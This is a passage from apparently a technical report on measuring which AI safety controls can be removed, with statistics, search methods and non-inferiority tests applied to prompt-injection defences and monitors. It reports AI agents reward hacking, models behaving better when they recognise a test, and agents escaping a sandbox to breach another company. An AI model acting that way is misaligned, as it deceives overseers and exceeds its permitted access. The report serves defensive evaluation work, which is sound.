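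| Defence | Model | Change in attack success at the two seeds | Margin | Stopped attacks in which the agent used no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warning | Mistral-Nemo-12B | −26.2, −25.1 points | 6.2 | 69% |
| warning | Llama-3.1-8B | −23.0, −21.2 | 20.2 | 35% |
| warning | Qwen3.5-9B | −10.0, −8.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| delimiters | Qwen3.5-9B | −8.2, −8.5 | 5.2 | 58% |
| delimiters | Qwen3-8B | +18.0, +20.5 | 8.0 | |

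The other 13 effects may still be real, because the test uses the worst case for every changed verdict. On Qwen3-32B, the sandwich defence lowered attack success by 18.5 and 16.0 points. Both reductions fell short of the 21.0-point margin, although that model's rate had varied by only 1.8 points in total across four seeds. The test is most useful when somebody could have picked a favourable seed or order. The margin covers only the seed, so another irrelevant detail could still explain an effect that passes.

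A team that draws its own random orders can detect smaller effects. Bounite and Iklassov gave each case a random tool order and used the same orders with and without the sandwich defence. The defence lowered attack success on Llama-3.1-8B in all eight fresh sets of orders, by an average of 4.8 points. If the defence had no effect, the chance of all eight changes going in the same direction would be 2/2⁸, or about 0.8%.

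### Agents that stop acting

The last column of the table is a warning about the four decreases. In this benchmark an attack succeeds only if the agent calls the attacker's tool, so an agent that calls no tools is perfectly safe and also useless. The attack success rate is the product of two numbers:

| | Cases with a tool call | Attack success in those cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, no defence | 94.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
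| Mistral-Nemo-12B, warning | 40.8% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no defence | 80.8% | 24.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 44.2% | 26.0% | 11.5% |

On Mistral-Nemo, the warning reduced both numbers. On Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters reduced only the first, so all of the apparent gain came from the agent doing less. The second number is an imperfect measure of safety, because the cases where a defended agent still acts may be easier or harder than the rest. The warning also cut Llama-3.1-8B's success on its ordinary tasks from 50.5% to 17.0%.

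Rejected requests can also pass for a control's effect. In four runs launched by mistake with the wrong client software, the model's server rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. On Mistral-Nemo, delimiters caused the server to reject 64 to 71 of the 400 cases. The benchmark counted those as failed attacks and reported a success rate of 30.0%, about the same as without delimiters. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, delimiters raised attack success from 30.3% to 35.6%.

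Bounite and Iklassov recommend marking such runs as inconclusive and reporting how many there are. A team should also report how often the agent acted, how often attacks succeeded when it did, and how many ordinary tasks it finished.

### Effects that belong to one model

In *NRT-Bench*'s control room, five AI agents running on the same model operate a simulated nuclear power plant while attackers send them messages. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as control of the reactor. The simulator determines whether this has happened, without relying on an AI grader.

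The benchmark's main experiment switched all ten guardrail layers on or off together in four settings, with 72 attack sessions for nearly every figure below:

| Setting | GPT-5.4 mini, guardrails off → on | Claude Haiku 4.5, guardrails off → on |
|---|---|---|
| normal operation, with safety adviser | 18.1% → 1.4% (−16.7 points) | 33.3% → 43.1% (+9.8) |
| normal operation, no adviser | 26.4% → 20.8% (−5.6) | 38.2% → 33.3% (−4.9) |
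| accident, with adviser | 40.3% → 29.2% (−11.1) | 33.3% → 33.3% (0.0) |
| accident, no adviser | 23.6% → 29.2% (+5.6) | 40.8% → 44.4% (+3.6) |

The paper's text reports the 11.1-point fall for the accident setting without an adviser, but its results table lists it under the setting with an adviser.

On average, the guardrails lowered attack success by 6.9 points on GPT and raised it by 2.1 points on Claude. One possible reason is that some layers act only on structured output, such as a formal request for an action, and Claude may have expressed more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose. Changing the model also changed the adviser. With the guardrails on in normal operation, adding the adviser cut attack success on GPT from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised it on Claude from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from impostors that the GPT adviser turned down.

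Of the eight changes in the table, only the 16.7-point fall is clearly larger than chance would produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ .001). We can be fairly confident that the guardrails helped GPT in one setting, and helped it more than they helped Claude there. The 9.8-point rise on Claude has a standard error of about 8 points, so the table doesn't establish that the guardrails harm Claude.

The attacks also differed, because the attacking AI wrote new messages for each model. The researchers later replayed 149 fixed sessions against four models. In the main experiment, attacks had succeeded 37.5% of the time against Claude and 23.7% against GPT. In the replay, they succeeded less often against Claude (8.7%) than against GPT (11.4%). A team that wants to know whether a guardrail's effect depends on the model should include fixed attacks, although these may miss weaknesses that only a new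 attack would expose.

Of the 149 sessions, 50 succeeded against at least one model and none against all four. If the four models failed independently at their measured rates, about 55 sessions would succeed against at least one. That is close to the observed 50, so the result does not suggest that the models have complementary strengths, although *NRT-Bench* describes their failures as nearly disjoint.

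A difference in the tools models had can also look like a difference between the models themselves. In Gomez's experiment on reward hacking, three OpenAI models ran without a text editor. They made only one of the 95 edits to test files, which may reflect the missing tool more than the models' dispositions.

### Graders that err differently

Many ablations rely on an AI model to decide whether an output is harmful. Suppose the true harm rate is r, the grader recognises a share s of harmful outputs, and it wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The measured rate is:

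measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

If switching on a control doesn't change s or f, the measured effect is (s − f) times the true effect. With s = 90% and f = 2%, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 8.8 points, a tolerable error.

A control that changes how outputs look can make the grader miss more harmful answers. Suppose a prompt makes the model add disclaimers to harmful answers without making them less harmful, and the grader then recognises only 60% of them. If 20% of answers are harmful with or without the prompt, the measured rate falls from 19.6% to 13.6%, and the prompt appears to reduce harmful answers by 6 percentage points.

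*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that graders' errors change with the model and the attack. Four AI graders judged outputs that people had also labelled, and they did little better than guessing on a set balanced between harmful and harmless outputs. One grader was right 45% of the time about Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time about a Gemma model's. Adding more graders does not reliably fix this, because on some topics the graders were almost unanimously wrong.

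These accuracy figures would be too harsh for grading in general, because people labelled only outputs that another AI grader had already called harmful. That sample included many borderline cases and false alarms. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs to be harmful. The study also didn't test whether graders' errors change when a defence is in use. It mentions circuit-breaking as a likely problem, since a model trained that way may answer harmful requests with nonsense.

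A team can check for this by having people label a random sample of outputs from both runs without knowing which run each came from. The sample must include outputs that the grader marked safe, because otherwise the team can't find harm that the grader missed. Where possible, it is better to use a direct measure, such as the simulator's record of lost safety functions or a check on whether a file changed.

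### Models that change between runs

A company that uses a model over the internet may not notice when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can alter a model's weights, safety policies and servers while customers keep using the same address. It cites earlier research in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that, after such a change, a published evaluation may describe a different system from the one customers receive.

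If a team tests the full stack in March and tests it without one control in June, any change in the model between the tests becomes part of the control's measured effect. A few days can matter too. Zhang and colleagues saw results drift by up to 10 points between collections. They first compared two versions of ECSO's input using results collected on different days, and the gaps between the versions were 33 to 60 points across four combinations of model and attack. When they collected results for both versions together, the gaps were 23 to 49 points.

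Even without an update, a hosted model may give different answers to the same input. When Bounite and Iklassov reran identical cases, 13.8% of verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The simplest protection is to alternate runs with the control on and off, so that a change in the model affects both. Repeating part of the reference run at the end shows whether results have drifted. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a check that uses fewer tokens and tests, through the API, the hypothesis that the model has not changed. Like any such test, it can raise false alarms and miss real changes.

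### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave better as a result. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which removing models' awareness of the test from their reasoning reliably increased misbehavior. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

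If a model recognises the test equally often with and without a control, it will misbehave less in both runs than it would in real work, and the control will probably look less useful than it is. The control may instead change how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model does harm in 2% of the sessions it thinks are tests and 10% of those it thinks are real work. If a monitor's notices raise the share of sessions it thinks are tests from 30% to 70%, the harm rate falls from 7.6% to 4.4%, even if the monitor never blocks anything.

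A sham monitor would reproduce this fall, but testing with one couldn't show whether the benefit would continue in deployment, where the same notices might not make the model suspect a test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures in two ways whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers count how often the model brings this up unprompted, and they ask it to tell records of tests from records of real use. The first measure misses suspicions the model doesn't express. The second shows what the model can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it notices while working. In an ablation, a team should take both measurements with the control on and off.

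*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that six ways of measuring whether open models recognize a test barely agreed with one another, so a low score on one is weak evidence that a model didn't recognize the test. The paper recommends rewriting test cases to resemble real use and varying their templates. This has limits because, according to the UK study, some high-stakes tasks are suspicious in themselves. Models rarely do such work yet, so a model given one of these tasks could reasonably guess that it is being tested.

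### How many runs are enough?

After all these precautions, a difference between two runs may still be due to chance. Take the leave-one-out score of the reporting channel in Gomez's experiment, where reward hacking rose from 5.3% with both controls to 9.7% without the channel. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about this many independent runs:

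n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For 5.3% and 9.7%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0502 + 0.0876) / 0.044² ≈ 560

For rarer harms, such as 0.1% and 0.2%, the number is much larger:

n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

Both comparisons involve a rough doubling of risk, but harmful runs are about 50 times rarer in the second. In both cases, the team needs to see a few dozen harmful runs in each condition. Even if all 360 of Gomez's runs per condition were independent, Gomez would miss a true difference of 4.4 points about 39% of the time.

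Using the same cases in both conditions can reduce the number of cases needed. The team needs about 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ² cases, where δ is the difference between the two rates and d is the share of cases whose outcome differs between the conditions. At best, every changed outcome goes in the same direction, so d equals δ, and 170 cases are enough to tell 5.3% from 9.7%. If the two outcomes of each case are unrelated, the formula again gives about 560.

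Running the same problem many times helps less than it seems to. If r is the correlation between runs on the same problem, n runs with m on each problem are worth about this many independent runs:

n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Gomez estimates that 40 runs on each of nine problems are equivalent to about 27 independent runs per condition, which corresponds to r ≈ 0.32. Unlimited runs on those nine problems would raise the figure only to 9 / 0.32 ≈ 28, so a tenth problem would add more information than any number of repeats. These figures are too low for comparing two conditions, because both used the same problems and some of the differences between problems cancel. But the control's effect can also vary from problem to problem, and measuring that variation better requires more problems.

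Repeated runs still help remove noise within a fixed set of cases. Bounite and Iklassov added an artificial 3-point effect to their data on 400 cases and tested for it 2,000 times. A test using one run per condition detected it 29.5% of the time, while a test averaging six runs per condition detected it every time. Such a test can establish an effect on those 400 cases but not on new ones.

### Many tests at once

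If a team tests 24 useless controls at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to matter is 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 24 ≈ 0.2%. To keep an 80% chance of telling 5.3% from 9.7%, the team would need about 1,100 runs per condition instead of 560. Holm's method limits the same risk but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 24, the next smallest with 0.05 / 23 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

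The largest of many measured effects also tends to be an overestimate, because a large estimate is often partly luck. Similarly, *NRT-Bench* urges caution about its most extreme results because they come from a single setting run with one seed. A team that picks out an effect for its size should retest it on new cases.

These corrections guard against crediting a useless control, but their stricter significance levels make it more likely that a study will miss a useful control's effect. That second error is worse for a team that wants to remove controls. If the team dropped every control without a significant effect, doing fewer runs would lead it to drop more controls.

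"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Gomez found no significant change in how often agents solved their problems when both controls were on. The estimate was a gain of 1.9 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 9.2. A team that could not accept a 5-point loss would need more data. The same reasoning applies to safety, so before removing a control a team should look at the worst increase in risk that the interval allows. (A non-inferiority test makes this comparison formal.)

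### A checklist

Before crediting a change in risk to a control, a team should:

- run the same model without the control, and count the model's refusals separately from the control's blocks
- give the control only the information it would have in service
- report how often the agent acted and how many ordinary tasks it finished, and mark failed runs as inconclusive
- vary irrelevant details such as the order of tools, using the same variations with the control on and off
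- repeat the ablation on every model it plans to use
- have people check a random sample of the grader's verdicts from both conditions
- alternate the conditions over time and keep a log of model versions
- measure how often the model recognises the test in each condition
- choose the number of cases and the correction for multiple tests in advance, and report confidence intervals

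## Which controls can be dropped?

Before a team removes any controls, it has to decide what the smaller stack must still achieve. If L_h is the highest acceptable risk of harm h, and C(S) is the cost of running the controls in S, the task is to find the selection with the lowest C(S) for which:

R_h(S) ≤ L_h for every harm h

Each harm needs its own limit, because with a single limit on total risk, a fall in common mishaps could hide a rise in data leaks. A control's drawbacks include expense, delay, false refusals and lost usefulness.

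Removing a control doesn't always save money. In the reward-hacking experiment, Gomez estimates that runs with the policy alone cost 14% more than runs with no controls, while runs with both the policy and the reporting channel cost 4% less, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing only the channel would therefore have raised the cost of running the models by about 19%. These figures leave out the time reviewers spent on reports, which agents filed in 95 of the 360 runs with both controls.

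A control with few drawbacks is also no use if it doesn't help to meet a limit. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) recommends simple filters, such as ones that block improbable text, for busy general-purpose assistants because they reduce speed and capability the least. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a filter of this kind stopped almost no attacks.

### Minimal, smallest and cheapest sets

A control set is minimal if it meets the limits but would break one if the team removed any of its controls. A minimal set may be neither the smallest set that meets the limits (the one with the fewest controls) nor the cheapest (the one with the lowest C(S)). Suppose the risk limit is 5%. Control A alone brings risk down to 4%, and so do controls B and C together, but neither B nor C is enough alone. Then {A} and {B, C} are both minimal. If A costs 5 units and B and C cost 3 each, {B, C} is neither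 the smallest nor the cheapest, because {A} has one fewer control and costs 5 units instead of 6.

The same situation occurs in software debugging. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a program that crashed a compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a computer can run. Turning on all 31 of the compiler's optimization options prevented the crash, and an automated search found one option that was enough by itself. That option could change what the compiled program does, so Zeller excluded it and searched again, and found another that worked alone. With the other 29 on together, the compiler still crashed. A single search would have found only the first option, without showing that a better one existed.

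Gomez's results for Claude Fable 5 follow the same pattern, in that either control alone cut reward hacking from 11% to zero. If those rates are accurate, either control could be dropped without exceeding a 5% limit, but not both.

Even if no single control can be dropped from a set, a smaller set may still work. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, hacked least with both controls, but it hacked more with either one alone than with none. Under a 25% limit, it would pass with both controls, fail with either one alone, and pass with neither, at 24.4%. Zeller calls a set "1-minimal" if no single control can be removed, and "minimal" only if no smaller selection from it works. If adding a control never raises risk, every 1-minimal set is also minimal. Gemini's differences could be due to chance, but a team can guard against this problem with little extra work by also testing the system with no controls.

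Some authors use "minimal" more loosely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends a "minimal defense-in-depth stack" of five groups of controls, including safety training, sandboxing and human review of irreversible actions. This is a list of sensible precautions rather than a set that needs every control to meet a stated risk limit.

### Searching for a smaller set

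Testing every combination of controls would find the cheapest set, but it is practical only for small stacks or for controls whose verdicts a team can record once and recombine. Otherwise, the team needs a search that tests only a small share of the combinations.

Backward elimination starts with the full stack. The team tests removing each control, drops the one whose removal raises risk least, and repeats until every further removal would break a limit. A quicker version goes through the controls once, perhaps starting with the most expensive, and drops each one if the remaining set still meets the limits. If adding a control never raises risk, one pass is enough to reach a minimal set, because a control that couldn't be dropped earlier will still be needed once the set is smaller.

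The order in which the team tries dropping controls affects which minimal set it finds. In the example above, starting with the most expensive control drops A and leaves {B, C}, at a cost of 6, while starting with B leaves {A}, at a cost of 5. The team can repeat the pass in several orders and keep the cheapest result.

Forward selection starts with no controls and keeps adding whichever one reduces risk most until the set meets the limits. It can fail when two controls work only together. For example, the candidates could be the flagging monitor, the reviewer who checks only flagged commands, and a filter that works independently of both, with a limit of 5%.

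| Controls on | Risk |
|---|---|
| none | 20% |
| monitor | 20% |
| reviewer | 20% |
| filter | 12% |
| monitor + filter | 12% |
| reviewer + filter | 12% |
| monitor + reviewer | 4% |
| all three | 2.4% |

Forward selection adds the filter and then stops at 12%, because neither remaining control helps by itself. Backward elimination drops the filter but keeps the monitor and the reviewer, which together meet the limit. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, forward selection would stop before adding anything, because each control alone had a worse result than using no controls.

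A weakness of backward elimination is that it assumes the full stack meets the limits. If the full stack breaks a limit, some of its controls may be doing harm, as the guardrails in *NRT-Bench* may have done on Claude. The team should therefore also try forward selection before concluding that it needs more controls.

Delta debugging removes controls in groups. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, developed it to shrink an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. For a safety stack, it works like this:

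1. Split the controls into two halves and test each half alone. If one half meets the limits, discard the other and start again with the half that works.
2. If neither half is enough, split the controls into quarters. Test each quarter alone, then test the set without each quarter.
3. Whenever a smaller set meets the limits, continue from that set. If none does, split the controls into finer groups.
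4. Stop when the groups are single controls and removing any of them breaks a limit.

The number of tests depends on how many controls the stack needs. Each test measures one selection of controls on the whole test set, and the counts exclude the reference run.

| Method | Tests for n controls | Tests for 24 controls |
|---|---|---|
| every combination | 2ⁿ | 16,777,216 |
| backward elimination, best removal each round | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 300 |
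| backward elimination, one pass | n | 24 |
| forward selection | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 300 |
| delta debugging, best case | at most 2 log₂ n | 9 |
| delta debugging, worst case | n² + 3n | 648 |

Delta debugging is fastest when a single control is enough and every set containing it works. The method suits problems where nearly everything is irrelevant. In one of Zeller's examples, it took 57 tests to reduce an 896-line web page to the one line that crashed a browser. In a safety stack of 24 controls, a larger share probably matters, so one backward pass will often be quicker.

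Two details of Zeller's method apply to any of these searches. If a test ends as "unresolved", the search treats it as a failure to reproduce the crash. A team should likewise keep a control if the test of removing it was inconclusive. The result also depends on how precisely the team defines success. When Zeller required the shortened input to crash the program at the same place as the original, some inputs that had previously shrunk to two or three characters needed more than 50. Similarly, a team that sets limits on more harms will usually have to keep more controls.

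### Non-inferiority testing

These searches assume that a test can tell whether a set meets a limit. With random error, a measured rate just below the limit isn't enough, and neither is a finding of "no significant difference". Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the smaller stack. The team fixes a margin δ, the largest increase in risk it will accept, and drops the control only if:

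upper confidence limit of [R(S) − R(N)] < δ

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to show that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than an existing one. The US drug regulator, the FDA, published guidance on these tests in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). The European regulator, the EMA, notes that such trials usually rely on a two-sided 95% confidence interval, and that researchers can set margins for safety outcomes as well as for how well a treatment works.

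*SafeStart* (2026) applied the test to language models that save computing power by using fewer of their internal sub-networks at a time. Its method passes on a model if the upper end of the 90% interval for the change in harmful responses is below 3 percentage points. This is less strict than using a 95% interval, because it leaves a 5% chance of error on that side instead of 2.5%.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can choose one that the data will satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of ways to steer models by altering their internal activity, used a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were in. All five comparisons fell within it, and the paper correctly labels the analysis exploratory. *SafeStart* set the 3-point margin for its main set of tests after two models had run, and reports the results for the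 five later models separately.

Gomez's pooled results show how the test works with a fixed limit instead of a margin. Suppose a company decides in advance that reward hacking must stay below 10%:

| Controls on | Runs with reward hacking (of 360) | Rate | Upper 95% limit | Meets the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 85 | 23.6% | 28% | no |
| channel | 54 | 15.0% | 19% | no |
| policy | 35 | 9.7% | 13% | no |
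| both | 19 | 5.3% | 8% | yes |

The policy alone fails because, although its measured rate is under 10%, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. Only the pair passes, so it is the one minimal set for this limit.

Comparing the policy alone with the policy and channel together leads to the same decision. Dropping the channel raised reward hacking by 4.4 points, with an upper 95% limit of about 8.3 points if the runs are independent. With a margin of 3 points, or even 8, the channel would have to stay. With a 9-point margin it could be dropped, so a company should choose the margin before seeing the result.

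All these intervals are too narrow because the runs use the same nine problems. If Gomez's estimate of about 27 effective runs per condition also holds with both controls on, the upper bound for the pair rises from 8% to about 20%, so the pair fails the 10% limit too. The evidence would then support neither set, and the company would need to test on more problems before it could use that limit.

The pooled rates can also give the wrong answer for the model a company uses. All 19 cases of hacking that remained with both controls on came from the two Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked in 11 of 45 runs (24.4%), so the pair of controls would fail on that model. The other six models never hacked with both controls on, and four of them never hacked with the policy alone.

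### Choosing a margin

A margin should reflect how much additional harm a company can accept. If an agent does 10,000 jobs a year and the company will accept at most 100 more incidents, the margin is 1 percentage point. Smaller margins require far more data. When two stacks have the same true risk of 5%, a team needs about 830 independent runs of each for an 80% chance of passing a test with a 3-point margin, and about 7,400 for a 1-point margin.

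The smaller stack has to pass the test for every harm, so the team doesn't need a stricter significance level to account for multiple tests. The team must still collect enough data on the harm that is hardest to measure.

If a test can't detect weakened protection, almost any control will appear safe to remove. In Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude, almost no attacks succeeded even without the extra safeguards, so removing them would easily pass a 1-point margin, even though they might help against stronger attacks. The team should therefore first show that the test can detect a weakened stack, for example by running the test with no controls.

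Small margins add up if a team removes controls one after another. Suppose it drops five controls, each time comparing the new stack with the previous one and allowing risk to rise by up to 2 points. Every removal could pass while total risk rises by nearly 10 points. Comparing each new stack with the original full stack prevents this. If the team searches through dozens of sets of controls, it also needs to test the final set on new cases.

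### When no failures occur

A team may see no harm at all in a test of a smaller stack. The true rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) describes it as very accurate for large samples.

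| Risk limit | Independent runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 470 runs to meet a 1% limit.

With the policy alone, Claude Fable 5 did not hack in any of 45 runs. These were five runs on each of nine problems, equivalent to about 20 independent runs at the correlation Gomez estimates for the pooled runs. The upper bound on the hacking rate is therefore about 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit, so the company has to keep the channel until it has tested more problems. If all 45 runs had been independent, the upper bound would have been 3/45, or 6.7%, and the company could have dropped the channel.

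The rule is a poor way to compare stacks. Suppose the full stack had no failures in 300 runs and a smaller one had none in 3,000. Their upper limits are 1% and 0.1%, so the smaller stack looks ten times safer, but only because the team tested it more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments, and that combining several of its limits makes the result too pessimistic. For example, if a team checked 300 runs for ten harms and found none, adding the ten limits of 1% would give 10%. But since the 300 runs contained none of the ten harms, the limit for all ten together is also 1%.

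### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers also have to decide which of many overlapping safeguards deserve the most attention. They build a model of how a plant's components can fail, use it to estimate the risk of an accident, and then change one component at a time in the model. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two measures for this purpose. Applied to a control i, risk achievement worth (RAW) is how many times higher the risk would be without it:

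RAW(i) = R(N ∖ {i}) / R(N)

Risk reduction worth (RRW) is how many times lower the risk would be if the control worked perfectly:

RRW(i) = R(N) / R(N with i perfect)

A third measure, Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), is the share of the total risk that involves a failure of the component. Analysts often calculate it as the share that would disappear if the component never failed:

FV(i) = [R(N) − R(N with i perfect)] / R(N) = 1 − 1/RRW(i)

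RAW expresses the leave-one-out comparison as a ratio, so a team can calculate it from an ordinary ablation. With both of Gomez's controls as the full stack, the values are:

- channel: 35 / 19 = 1.8
- policy: 54 / 19 = 2.8

Reward hacking would be 1.8 times as common without the channel and 2.8 times as common without the policy. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be wide: roughly 1.1 to 3.2 for the channel and 1.7 to 4.7 for the policy. RAW is undefined for the six models that never hacked with both controls on, because their R(N) is zero.

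An ablation can't measure RRW or FV, because no one can swap in a perfect version of a control. But a team can estimate them by counting the failures that a perfect version would have prevented. Suppose 40 harmful actions get past the coding agent's full stack, and 10 of them result from prompt injections that the input filter should have caught. A perfect filter would leave 30, so the filter's RRW is 40/30 = 1.33 and its FV is 10/40 = 25%. If 120 harmful actions would get through without the filter, its RAW is 120/40 = 3.

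Vesely and colleagues recommend using RRW to choose what to improve and RAW to choose what to keep in good working order. In this example, the team should keep the filter but may find better uses for its money than improving it. A control with a RAW close to 1 is a candidate for removal, whatever its RRW. Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, apply the measures to human actions as well as design features, so a team could score human approval in the same way as a filter.

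These measures share some of the weaknesses of leave-one-out scores. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed them in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). It pointed out that each component in a group can look unimportant even when the group matters, and that leaving out part of the risk, such as fires or human error, distorts the scores. A test set without honest mistakes would similarly distort the scores for AI controls.

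The committee also criticized the cut-off values as somewhat arbitrary. One scheme rated a component as highly significant if its RAW was above 2 and its FV above 0.005, with separate cut-offs for very high values of either. The policy's RAW is above 2 and the channel's is below it, but the uncertainty ranges of both estimates include 2. The committee preferred to measure a decision's effect on total risk directly where possible. An AI developer can usually do this by running the stack without the controls it is considering dropping.

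### Backups

A backup can have a RAW of 1 and still be worth keeping. Take the two redundant controls A and B, where risk is 20% with neither and 4% with either or both. Removing B from the pair changes nothing as long as A works, so B's RAW is 4/4 = 1. If A breaks down, B is the only reason that risk doesn't rise to 20%:

| | A and B installed | Only A installed |
|---|---|---|
| everything works | 4% | 4% |
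| A has failed | 4% | 20% |

An ordinary ablation tests only the first row. The difference in the second row is easy to overlook because A rarely fails. If A is down for 2% of the year, average risk without B is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 20 = 4.3%, which still meets a 5% limit. But attackers may notice the failure or cause it. If half of all attacks arrive while A is down, average risk without B is 12%.

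In Anthropic's approval experiment, human approval would have stopped only 6 dangerous commands that the action classifier missed, but 143 if the classifier had failed and let everything through.

The remedy is to repeat the ablation with each remaining control failed in turn. To decide whether to drop control i, the team compares these two risks for every other control j:

R(N ∖ {j}) and R(N ∖ {i, j})

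Testing one candidate control in a stack of 24 alongside each of the others takes 23 runs with both controls off, plus the 23 leave-one-out runs for the other controls. Testing all 276 pairs takes 276 runs, in addition to the full-stack run and the 24 leave-one-out runs. If the team already has a reduced set of eight controls in mind, it needs only eight further runs, each with one of the eight failed.

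The team can set a higher risk limit for runs that test a single failure, since it expects to operate with a failed control only briefly. With limits of 5% in normal operation and 10% after any single failure, {A} no longer qualifies and {A, B} becomes the minimal set. The stricter gate in *Masked Erosion* applies the same principle by testing the loss of any one layer.

Some nuclear operators avoid importance measures and look for "success paths", combinations of components that are enough to prevent an accident. The reactor-safety committee agreed that this approach may have advantages for defence in depth. A team could do something similar by keeping two minimal sets of controls, each sufficient on its own, with no control in common. If adding a control never raises risk, at least one set still works when any single control fails. The channel and the policy would be two such sets on Claude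 Fable 5 if their results of zero hold up on more problems.

In these runs, each control should fail the way the team expects it to fail in deployment, whether by blocking every command or by approving every command. Controls that depend on the same model or server, such as the three local checks in MAS-Guard, have to fail together.

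## What can a minimal control set justify?

A team that has tested a reduced set of controls, S, can claim at most, with 95% confidence, that S keeps the rate of each harm h below its limit L_h for the model, use, and attacker resources in the test.

Suppose the coding agent's team wants to drop human approval. It tests the agent with the other five controls on 300 independent cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in a web page. No data leaks in any of them. By the rule of three, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1% on cases like these. If the simulated attackers had 20 attempts each and the agent was fixing bugs in the company's code, the claim doesn't cover an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts or an agent that runs the company's servers.

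The 95% confidence level accounts only for random variation in which cases the team drew. It doesn't account for leaks the grader may have missed, or for the possibility that the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual. The claim is weaker still if the team calculated the risk of S from other combinations instead of testing S itself.

### What does not follow

The claim covers only the threats tested. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

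Some failures also appear only in longer or freer use than a test allows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

The claim also doesn't carry over to a different model. One component of the defensive prompt in *SafeRedirect* was unnecessary for Grok but necessary for Kimi. An upgrade can also make the model more capable while the controls stay the same. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch between safeguards and a model's actual capabilities as a hazard in its own right.

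A minimal set also doesn't show that the dropped controls are useless. A team needs only R_h(S) for each harm to show that S is enough, but to show that control i is useless, it would have to show that adding i to any selection of the other controls never lowers risk. In a stack of six, that takes 32 comparisons per harm. A dropped control may belong to another minimal set. Because controls can interfere with one another, a larger set that contains S still needs its own test.

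### From an ablation to a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counts both training and applying safeguards as part of development.

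For the coding agent without human approval, the argument could have seven steps:

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The limits cover every harm that matters in this use | a threat model, incident records, outside review |
| The tests are at least as hard as real use | attackers with at least as much access as real ones, comparison with live sessions |
| S keeps each harm below its limit | direct runs of S on new cases, with confidence limits |
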